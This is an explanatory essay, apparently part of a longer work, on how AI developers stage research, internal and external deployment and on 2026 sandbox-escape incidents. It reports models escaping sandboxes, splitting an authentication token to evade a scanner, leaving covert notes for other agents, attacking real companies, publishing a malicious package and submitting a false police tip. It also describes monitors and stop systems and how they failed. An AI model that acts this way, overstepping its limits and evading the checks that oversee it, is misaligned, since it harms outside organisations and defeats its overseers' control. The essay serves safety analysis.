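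GPT-2 only wrote text for people to read, so publishing it was the live test. But a model that can run code and browse the web can affect outside systems as soon as an employee connects it to them.

### The first live users are employees

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the stages in detail. In the research stage, staff train, test and use the model in isolation. In internal deployment, the model can reach the internet and the company's workplace chat (Slack), source code and computing infrastructure. OpenAI calls the move to internal deployment a major change in risk.

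During internal deployment, a model may have much wider permissions than a customer would give it, although fewer people use it and most of them presumably don't want to cause harm. A model working for OpenAI's engineers can edit OpenAI's source code, which a customer's chatbot can't do, and that code may include the software that monitors the model. The delivery robot's risk to others grew with every stage from the yard to the city, but a language model may be able to do some kinds of damage earlier, when only a few hundred people have access to it.

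A check done only before public release misses any model the developer doesn't plan to release. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was a research model with no planned release.

### What OpenAI requires at each step

A model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review to move to the next stage. The table summarizes the stages as 日本時事新聞 reports them.

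| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI checks or installs first | What it leaves for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Tools inside an isolated environment | Isolation, monitoring, a central stop function | Completed safety training, release tests |
| Internal deployment | Internet, Slack, source code, company infrastructure | Tests of alignment and of how easily the model can be monitored, misuse filters, monitoring | Wider safety tests, published results |
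| External deployment | Whatever customers connect to it | More alignment and safety tests, simulated attacks, a published report, outside tests for the most capable models | Investigating misuse across accounts |

OpenAI relies mainly on isolation during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. A model under development may also not have finished its safety training. It works in a sandbox with few permissions, and a virtual machine separates the sandbox from the underlying computer. A network boundary cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. OpenAI continually has teams of its strongest models try to break through these layers so that engineers can close the gaps.

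OpenAI has also built a central system called Control Room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that produce the output, so it still works if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in an experiment. This is a sound design because the stop doesn't depend on the software being stopped. If Control Room fails, the frontier models it controls in research also stop.

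A 35-second delay can still be long when many agents are running. OpenAI once set 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier-Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics. In 35 seconds, that many agents do about 97 hours of work, which would take a single agent four days. The company says the delay comes from stored permission checks and that it is trying to shorten it.

Someone must also decide when to use the stop button. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how this worked in August. Detectors examined the model's internal activity at every token (a word or fragment of a word) and passed suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was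 false. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, research work stopped automatically if a monitor detected that a model had reached the internet, so staff no longer had to decide whether to pause work after the clearest kind of breach.

Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and its monitorability, meaning how easily a monitor can tell what the model is doing. For example, a model that fakes a result is easier to catch if it states its plan in its reasoning. Some alignment tests look for specific failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay recorded work from Codex, the company's programming assistant, to see how the new model would behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes adversarial auditing as a third method, alongside these tests and monitoring.

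OpenAI also installs classifiers, separate programs that try to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, configured as they will be for the public. They filter employees' requests because someone who stole an employee's account would otherwise have an unfiltered model. Staff who use Codex must normally turn on Auto-Review, which checks risky-looking actions and sends them back to the user. Monitors watch everything the model does, mainly for signs that it is sending confidential data out of the company.

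External deployment exposes the model to strangers who will deliberately try to make it cause harm. OpenAI therefore runs more safety tests beforehand, attacks its own safeguards with automated tools, and publishes the results in a "system card". Staff also review the alerts from internal deployment to see whether the model's behavior has changed. This is one of the better ideas in the scheme because it uses evidence from the first live stage to prepare for the next.

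According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI names the kinds of tests a model must pass but not the scores it needs, much as California leaves the content of closed-course tests to the carmaker. Reviewers also need time to read the results. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October that the company was moving too fast to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Outsiders can't easily judge which account is closer to the truth, but a review can't do much if the launch date is fixed before it starts.

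### Do the checks come before or after internal use?

Most large laboratories have a written framework that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, finds that these policies specify when to run evaluations, such as during training and before and after deployment. They also commit companies to halting development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. If a policy doesn't count use by the company's own staff as deployment, staff may use a model before its pre-deployment evaluations are run.

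OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", the safeguards must also protect against harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on September 1, 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

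The Critical threshold is awkward to apply because nobody can measure a model's capability until the model exists. By the time a test shows that training needs stronger protection, some of the training has already happened without it. OpenAI handled this reasonably well with Astra. It tightened the rules on August 7, when it had only preliminary evidence, and confirmed the rating 25 days later.

Another solution is to base the threshold on something the developer can calculate before training starts, such as how much computing power goes into a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers legal duties, including those under the EU AI Act, depends partly on computing power, although it is a crude measure of danger.

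Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covered public releases first. The company reviews a safety case before it externally launches a model that has reached one of the framework's "critical capability levels". In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that might greatly speed up AI research. The extension did not cover smaller internal trials, or internal use of models with other dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks.

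The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied deployment safeguards to employees as well as customers. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added a waiting period, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei reasons that the wait keeps a new model from immediately improving its successor and gives people more time to study it.

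Reece considers 14 days short but probably effective at slowing that loop. The rule covers only one kind of internal use and, as quoted, doesn't require the model to pass any test by day 14. A delay between the first and second volunteers in a drug trial protects people only if someone examines the first volunteer and can call off the second dose. Anthropic's researchers may well do the equivalent, but the promise would be stronger if it specified which results would extend the wait.

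On paper, all three companies now have some protection before or during internal use, but the triggers differ. At OpenAI the trigger is moving the model out of isolation, at Google it was the model's capabilities together with the scale of its use, and at Anthropic, under a new rule, it is what staff want to use the model for. OpenAI's trigger is the best suited to finding unexpected problems, because nobody has to know in advance which capability will cause trouble.

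These frameworks generally handle unexpected dangers poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on how well they manage risk, and most got close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown dangers. The frameworks concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several of these companies have changed their rules since then, so the scores may not reflect their current frameworks.

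### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes one of the clearest public examples of a failed internal deployment. The company had built a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. A limited number of staff were using it under monitoring when it began to do things that OpenAI's tests had not covered.

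In one case, the model was taking part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the result only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published its result.

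OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak seems to have done no harm and may even have helped the contest, but it shows how little time a company has to reverse what a model does online.

In the second, more worrying case, the model had to solve a problem and found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them from the computer that graded the submissions, but a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a digital key that gives access to a system. The model then split the key in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never detected the complete key. It wrote, in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing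 this to get past the scanner.

A program that checks one action at a time could classify each of those steps as harmless, since splitting a piece of text is ordinary programming. The purpose becomes clear only from the whole sequence, which OpenAI calls a trajectory.

Shorter tests would miss such behavior because they allow fewer attempts. Suppose each attempt to get around a restriction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. A model that gives up after ten attempts gets through about 1% of the time, while one that makes 1,000 attempts against the same sandbox gets through about 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that learns from its failures will probably do better.

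OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

1. It turned the observed failures into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, because models had been forgetting them.
3. It built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
4. It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

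To test the new monitoring, OpenAI recreated a few of the internal environments where the model had misbehaved and reran the model in them with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

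This was a sensible retest, but the sample was small. If the monitor had missed nothing serious in 30 replays, the 3/n rule would only rule out a serious miss rate above 10%. The replays also came from known failures, the same kind of material that OpenAI had used to build its new tests. They could show that the company had dealt with those failures, but they were weaker evidence about failures it hadn't yet seen. The model also didn't always repeat the original misbehavior, so the monitor may have had little to catch in some runs.

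The low-severity label also deserves some doubt. In one missed case, the model explored other machines and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. In another, its commands kept freezing, so it issued one that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. If OpenAI rated this as minor because nothing happened, the rating partly reflects luck, and a near miss should be rated by the harm it could have caused.

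OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so a developer also needs a limited, monitored deployment that it can pause. That is right, and the company was able to stop because it had started small and was watching. But it could have found the model's persistence in the sandbox. Engineers knew they had designed the model to work for a long time, so they could have predicted that it would persist, even if its exact tricks were hard to predict. To test this, they could have given it a task it couldn't finish without breaking a rule, planted a weakness in a second, outer sandbox, and left it running overnight.

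In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Mowshowitz praises the company for pausing and for describing the failures in detail, but doubts that its changes addressed the cause. If a model will break restrictions to finish a task whenever it can, better monitoring mainly reduces how often it succeeds. The split-key incident supports this criticism more strongly than the GitHub one. In the GitHub case, the model had conflicting instructions, and a better memory for the user's wishes might have helped. In the split-key case, the model explained how it was evading a control, so a lapse in memory doesn't account for its behavior.

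For a limited internal deployment, a good monitor may still be enough, just as a mediocre self-driving car may be fit for testing with an alert driver. This argument weakens as access increases, because the monitor has to catch more attempts. The monitoring also has to cover everywhere the model can act. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI watched its internal deployments closely but, by its own account, had not extended the same monitoring to every test and training run in which models used tools.

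### A written argument before training continues

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that score well. For an AI agent, the tasks may involve repeatedly running programs and using software tools, and nobody looks at most of the attempts. If a gap in the isolation lets the model reach systems outside the sandbox, the training run is already a live test. Training also shapes the model's habits, so if a task can be solved by cheating and the scoring program doesn't detect it, the model is rewarded for cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

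OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes moving the first formal check earlier, to before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company wants to require structured safety documentation at that point, and ideally a full safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of behavior emerge as models become more capable.

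According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account of OpenAI's guidelines, the documentation would cover training, isolation and monitoring. To show that training isn't teaching the model bad habits, the team would review the training data and use AI agents to find and repair tasks that reward cheating. It would also track whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behavior in response. For isolation, the guidelines call for several layers of protection, continual attempts to break them, and records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. If staff didn't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

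Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case would then write a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team would have to respond to the report before the case went to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

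The dissent report may be the most useful of these ideas. People who have worked on a training run for months want it to go ahead, and they are likely to notice evidence in its favor. A colleague whose job is to find the weakest step has a reason to ask whether the tests ran long enough, or whether two supposedly separate barriers depend on the same server. California's rules for self-driving cars don't require anything like a dissent report.

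Under the guidelines, the company must also be ready to pause every affected run immediately if someone discovers a new security flaw that undermines the safety case. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) also reports that staff must be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. This matters because laboratories use models to write code and produce training data for other models, and shutting down a misaligned model doesn't remove what it has already contributed. Similarly, OpenAI's withdrawal of the GitHub submission didn't remove the method from other people's entries.

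OpenAI has already tried a form of step-by-step approval. In August 2026, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring. It delayed its largest planned run for longer and used smaller runs to test the safeguards and collect evidence of alignment. This resembles a drug trial that starts with a low dose, and it has the same weakness, since a small run may not produce the behavior that appears in a large one.

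These checks cost money as well as time. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitored. That is a lot for a company short of computing power, though probably less than it would lose by halting every run after a break-in. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. Neither 卜 nor 杨 mentions a maximum failure rate or any other number that would require a reviewer to refuse. Outside assessors have since begun to examine models during training and internal use, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

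### What laboratories tune after release

Laboratories openly adjust several things once a model is in use:

- how readily monitors and filters interrupt a session
- which accounts they investigate or close
- which vetted users get access to stronger abilities
- the model's tone and general manner

Like a hospital's sepsis alarm, a monitor looks for rare events, so most of its alerts will be false. If it flags 1% of harmless sessions, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms in every 100,000, and users will soon learn to click through them. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-horizon model deliberately cautious. It then reduced the needless interruptions, and says it did so without weakening the safeguards. To be sure of that, it would have to rerun the replay tests after each adjustment, just as the robot's engineers repeat the obstacle check whenever they make the robot stop less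 often for plastic bags.

Some misuse is visible only after release. A person planning a cyberattack can spread the work over several accounts so that no single request looks suspicious. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search across accounts for such patterns and for people trying to copy its models. OpenAI can also offer more to users it has vetted, such as stronger cybersecurity abilities for defenders through its Daybreak program and a specialized model for life scientists through Rosalind. Both programs can start small and grow because OpenAI can withdraw access.

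In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and launched anyway. OpenAI began to reverse the update within days. It later decided that problems of this kind could block a launch, though other aspects of a model's tone could still be adjusted after release.

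## What did the test incidents of 2026 show had not been verified?

Several language models reached live environments in 2026 before anyone had decided to test them there, most of them during cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Developers use these tests to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it. They switch off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because the filters would hide what the model can do. Safety then depends almost entirely on the setup around the model.

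The testers relied on a sealed sandbox, a solvable task, clear limits on what the model could attack, someone watching, and a quick way to stop the test. In every incident at least one of these was missing, and usually nobody had checked whether it was in place.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to an internal research model working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 very difficult hacking tasks. Many copies of the model, called agents, worked on separate tasks at once. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

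OpenAI had tested this sandbox, but the sandbox let agents use a shared service for installing software, and that service had its own internet connection. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and reached the internet through it. They also used it to leave notes for one another, although they should have been working alone. Because an agent that discovered a weakness could tell the others, the sandbox had to withstand their combined efforts for days, and testing it against one agent at a time can't show that it will.

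Nobody had confirmed that all the tasks could be solved. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. Part of the difference may arise because agents that are stuck for longer have more time to find the notes.

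Many agents carried on after they had the flag. They had obtained it by cheating, and some had read online that the test also checks how a model found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the days the agents spent attacking Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

The dates show how long this went on before anyone with the authority to stop it understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
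|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices notes and forbidden internet access |
| July 4 | The agents' activity crashes the shared service |
| July 5 | The security team opens an incident and later rebuilds the service; evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
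| July 11 to 12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it begins stopping the runs |

OpenAI's monitors, which read models' written reasoning, weren't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The restart in July is harder to excuse than the missing monitors. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the notes another team had seen in May. They fixed the faults they knew about and let the evaluations resume, and the agents were back online by July 8. Similarly, staff in the Rennes drug trial gave the next dose without finding out how the first patient was doing. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting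 it.

### Three incidents at one testing partner

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on July 21, and Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. The earliest break-ins dated from April. None of the organizations had contacted Anthropic, and the two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

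All six runs took place in environments from Irregular, an outside testing partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online without either company knowing. Claude didn't have to break out of the environment to reach the internet. The instructions also set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

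In one challenge, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked it. It took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the company was real, but continued anyway. A web search for the name before the test would have prevented the confusion.

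In another challenge, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site where most programmers get Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in the roughly one hour before PyPI's own security removed it, and one of them gave Claude a way into a security company's systems. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026.

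In the third incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. This model did stop when it concluded that the target was real.

The same fault affected OpenAI, which reported that a misconfiguration had let its models reach the internet from Irregular's environments (OpenAI, 2026). In one test, a model attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Two of the largest AI companies had therefore accepted the same partner's assurance that its machines were offline, and neither found the error by testing the connection itself.

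Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had acted on false information they were given. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models tended to explain away good evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were too willing to cause harm to finish a task. Its checks before release had not shown that either problem was this severe. In particular, it had never given a model a hacking challenge that looked partly real and partly simulated and could not be solved within bounds.

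Anthropic also believes that a properly isolated environment would have prevented the incidents, and is very likely right. But this means that a single network setting, which the people relying on it had never checked, was protecting outsiders from a model that had its filters off and tended to persist.

### What a rate of one in 23,500 hides

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a pilot of 1,000 runs would show nothing about 96% of the time:

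(1 − 1/23,500)^1,000 ≈ 0.96

A developer would need about 70,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in. A team that ran the test 1,000 times, read every transcript and found nothing wrong could use the 3/n rule to rule out only a rate above one in 333.

The average is misleading, though, because all six runs came from one partner's environments, and four of them came from a single challenge. Suppose, for illustration, that only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs used environments with the fault. The break-in rate in those environments would be one in 167, and another 1,000 runs there would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one break-in. A pilot of any size in the other environments would produce none, because they didn't have the fault.

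An open connection is also present on every run, whether or not the model uses it, unlike a crash, which happens at random. A technician can therefore find it in a few seconds by trying to open a web page from the machine. That one attempt is better evidence of whether a connection is open than 1,000 clean runs. However, the technician has to repeat the test in each environment, and it would have missed the indirect route in OpenAI's sandbox, because finding that kind of weakness requires someone to try to break out.

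### The incident that the first search missed

The count of six runs was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems from the same partner's environments. Anthropic had used AI agents to search its records in July so that it could disclose the results quickly, and the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The total is now seven runs, but the seventh wasn't among the 141,006, so seven divided by 141,006 would be a meaningless rate.

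Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A filter for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is reassuring, but Claude was judging transcripts from other Claude models, and a model's repeated claims that its surroundings are fake may mislead a reviewer too.

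The January model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A test should give the model a command for giving up, and testers can check in a minute that the command ends the run. Of the safeguards missing in the four incidents, this seems the easiest to add.

Each of the seven runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of activity, so live monitoring would have had plenty of time to work. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Reviewers who read a random 10% of transcripts have a 53% chance of missing all six bad runs from the July count. If they read 1%, the chance is 94%. Even a reviewer who picks the right transcript learns of the break-in only after it has happened, and Anthropic found the January incident about seven months later.

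### Unplanned actions on ordinary websites

Models also did things on real websites that nobody wanted during tests and work that didn't involve hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of cases:

- exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on someone else's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required an access token or a fee
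- using link-shortening services to evade the limits on Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. The form was one that Philadelphia police use to collect tips about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted an invented tip. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter removed the tip before it reached detectives.

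Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. This is a fair description of the results, although the false tip had little impact partly because the police's spam filter caught it. A detective who had received the tip might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person.

Outsiders can't calculate how often this happens. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company didn't say how many cases it had found or how many transcripts it had reviewed.

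In some of the tests that Anthropic reviewed, Claude was deliberately given internet access so that Anthropic could grade it on realistic tasks. Those tests had no sealed sandbox, so their safety depended on Claude knowing which actions were out of bounds. Nobody seems to have checked well enough that it did. A tip form for murder cases is as easy to fill in as a newsletter signup form, so a model can't judge the stakes by how hard the task is. Someone has to tell the model which forms it may submit, then check on copies of the websites that it leaves the others alone and stops when it meets a restriction.

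### What Anthropic now asks for before a cyber evaluation

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) lists the practices the company now requires of every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic paused those outside tests until the practices were in place, and it follows the same practices in its own tests.

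| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Cut the sandbox off from the internet, except for the link to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation | Irregular's machines were online and nobody knew |
| Let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision | Ordinary tests can miss unknown flaws, and an evaluation may run thousands of times |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | A model that can't reach its target tends to look for another way to finish |
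| State the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, as instructions | Claude had no stated limits and a false description of its surroundings |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds | A later review finds the harm but doesn't prevent it |

Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction not to access the internet still applies if the test environment turns out to have a working connection. A model that was wrongly told it had no access, and then finds a connection, has to decide whether the testers made a mistake or the connection is part of the simulation. If it decides the connection is simulated, it can continue.

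The escape test has to be long because a short one doesn't prove much, which is presumably why Anthropic wants partners to do it "at length". If the model tries to get out 300 times and fails each time, the chance of an escape could still be 1% per attempt by the 3/n rule, and an evaluation of 3,000 runs could then produce about 30 escapes. The real number would probably be lower, because a model with a different task won't spend every run trying to get out. If the model does escape during the test, it has to stop and report it. The test takes place without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox in case the first one fails.

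Confirming that every task has a solution is sensible, but the most informative tasks for a very capable model are the ones nobody has solved, and some tasks in ExploitGym may have no known solution. If testers remove all of these, they can't measure the upper end of the model's ability. A reasonable compromise is to keep some of them and accept "I can't find a solution" as an answer. OpenAI is now training its models to recognize broken or impossible tasks and stop safely, which would help if it works.

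The first check alone would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. It would not have been enough for OpenAI, whose sandbox had passed its tests. The problem isn't limited to Anthropic's partner, since a review of Anthropic's own recent internal evaluations also found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

### How long it takes to stop a model

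Detecting a problem doesn't help much if staff can't stop the run quickly. In one case in September 2026, OpenAI detected the problem in under 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to stop the run. Control Room, the central stop system that OpenAI described in November, takes 35 seconds.

Claude published a package on PyPI, and fifteen systems installed it in roughly an hour, or about one every four minutes. If the testers had noticed after 15 minutes, about four systems would already have had it. If they had then needed two and a half hours to stop the model, the delay would have lasted longer than the package was online. If they had stopped the model in 35 seconds, nearly all of the remaining exposure would have come from the time needed to notice. Somebody would still have had to take down the package after the model stopped.

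A company can find out how long stopping takes without waiting for an incident. It can start a harmless run, have someone give the order to stop at an unannounced moment, and time how long the model keeps working. This drill should happen before the live test, like the test of the delivery robot's stop button, and should include the people who approve the order as well as the software.

Anthropic has added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape from a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it is carried out, ends the task and alerts someone, so the control doesn't depend on a person reacting in time. The classifier can only stop behavior it recognizes. But a false alarm in a test only means repeating the run, so Anthropic can make the classifier very sensitive.

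### Taking models off the live internet

Both companies have since reduced their models' access to the live internet, but in different parts of their work. In October, Anthropic switched off access for all of its internal evaluations, including tests of ordinary office tasks as well as hacking. Rijo reports that it will stay off until the company has confirmed that its new monitoring tools reliably catch the unwanted behavior. Customers can still use Claude online. As described, the measure also doesn't cover the staff's everyday use of Claude or the training environments with internet access, and Anthropic was still searching both for further cases. Its rules for outside partners allow exceptions for tests that need the internet, after a joint assessment of whether monitors can reliably stop a run that goes out of bounds.

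OpenAI's initial halt was wider. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it paused its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. By November, it had cut off the whole research stage, including training, from the internet. For models in training, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's, but it allows a model internet access once employees have started to use it.

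Disconnecting a model from the internet makes a test less realistic, because a human attacker can download tools and look things up. The model may therefore seem less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands. The UK AI Security Institute left the internet on for this reason in a July test that also went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this is no longer the institute's standard practice. Testers can recover some realism by copying useful tools and documents into the sandbox beforehand. This takes work and the copies are never complete, but the gaps harm nobody outside the company.

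### Measuring an ability before knowing how to contain it

The timing problem with OpenAI's Critical threshold also affects the tests that measure hacking ability. A developer needs the test result to decide how strong the sandbox should be, but has to choose the sandbox before running the test with the model's filters off. If the model is much better at hacking than expected, the sandbox was too weak for that test.

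One option is to choose the first sandbox for the worst plausible result rather than the expected one. OpenAI did roughly this when it tightened its rules for Astra early. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter rules. This approach takes time, and much of the effort is unnecessary if the model turns out to be mediocre. The extra work seems acceptable, since the next model will probably need the stronger sandbox anyway.

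The developer can also begin with a weaker test, and the incidents suggest what to limit. OpenAI found that most of the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in did an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, and the Claude runs went on for many hours. A first round could limit the model to one agent, an hour of work and tasks with known solutions. The team would read all the transcripts before raising any of these limits. A one-hour test won't catch a model that starts behaving badly after ten hours, so later rounds need the same scrutiny as the first.

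Some protections depend little on the model's ability. However skilled a model is, it can't exploit a shared service that isn't there, so removing shared services, passwords and network connections from the sandbox is safer than estimating whether the model could get past them. The usual setup can't be completely isolated, because the sandbox has to exchange data with the computers that run the model. Anthropic's rules allow only that connection, so testers have one link to guard and check before each evaluation.

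## Can a laboratory test show what a system will do live?

A developer can require a system to pass many off-line tests and still know little about how it will behave live if the tests don't resemble live conditions. For example, monkeys tolerated the experimental drug TGN1412 well, but the first six men to receive it ended up in intensive care.

Laboratory conditions sometimes differ from live ones, as when a simulator has the wrong kind of pavement. Engineers know a good deal about finding and correcting such differences. Language models add a harder problem, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in live use.

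### Checking a simulator against the road

Engineers validate a driving simulator by having it reproduce real test drives. They drive a real vehicle toward a dummy on a closed course, record the commands and sensor data, and give the simulated vehicle the same commands. Then they compare where the two vehicles stopped and when each detected the dummy. They should decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept. They should also set aside some track runs to check the simulator after adjusting it, because a simulator adjusted until it matches every recorded run may not match any others.

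Small errors in the simulator can matter a lot. Once the delivery robot's brakes engage, its stopping distance is roughly

v² ÷ (2 × μ × g)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the grip of the surface. At 6 kilometers an hour and a grip of 0.7, the robot stops in 20 centimeters. On wet leaves with a grip of 0.2, it needs 71 centimeters, which is more than the half meter its specification allows. If the simulator uses 0.7 everywhere, the robot passes every time. A technician with a tape measure and a bag of leaves could find the mistake in an afternoon.

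Engineers can test new driving software by running it through a recorded street scene, but the recording is only accurate while the software drives as the original car did. If the software brakes earlier, the recorded cyclist behind it will keep coming as if nothing had changed. The engineers then need a model of how cyclists react, which is harder to measure than the road surface, and they have to validate that model as well.

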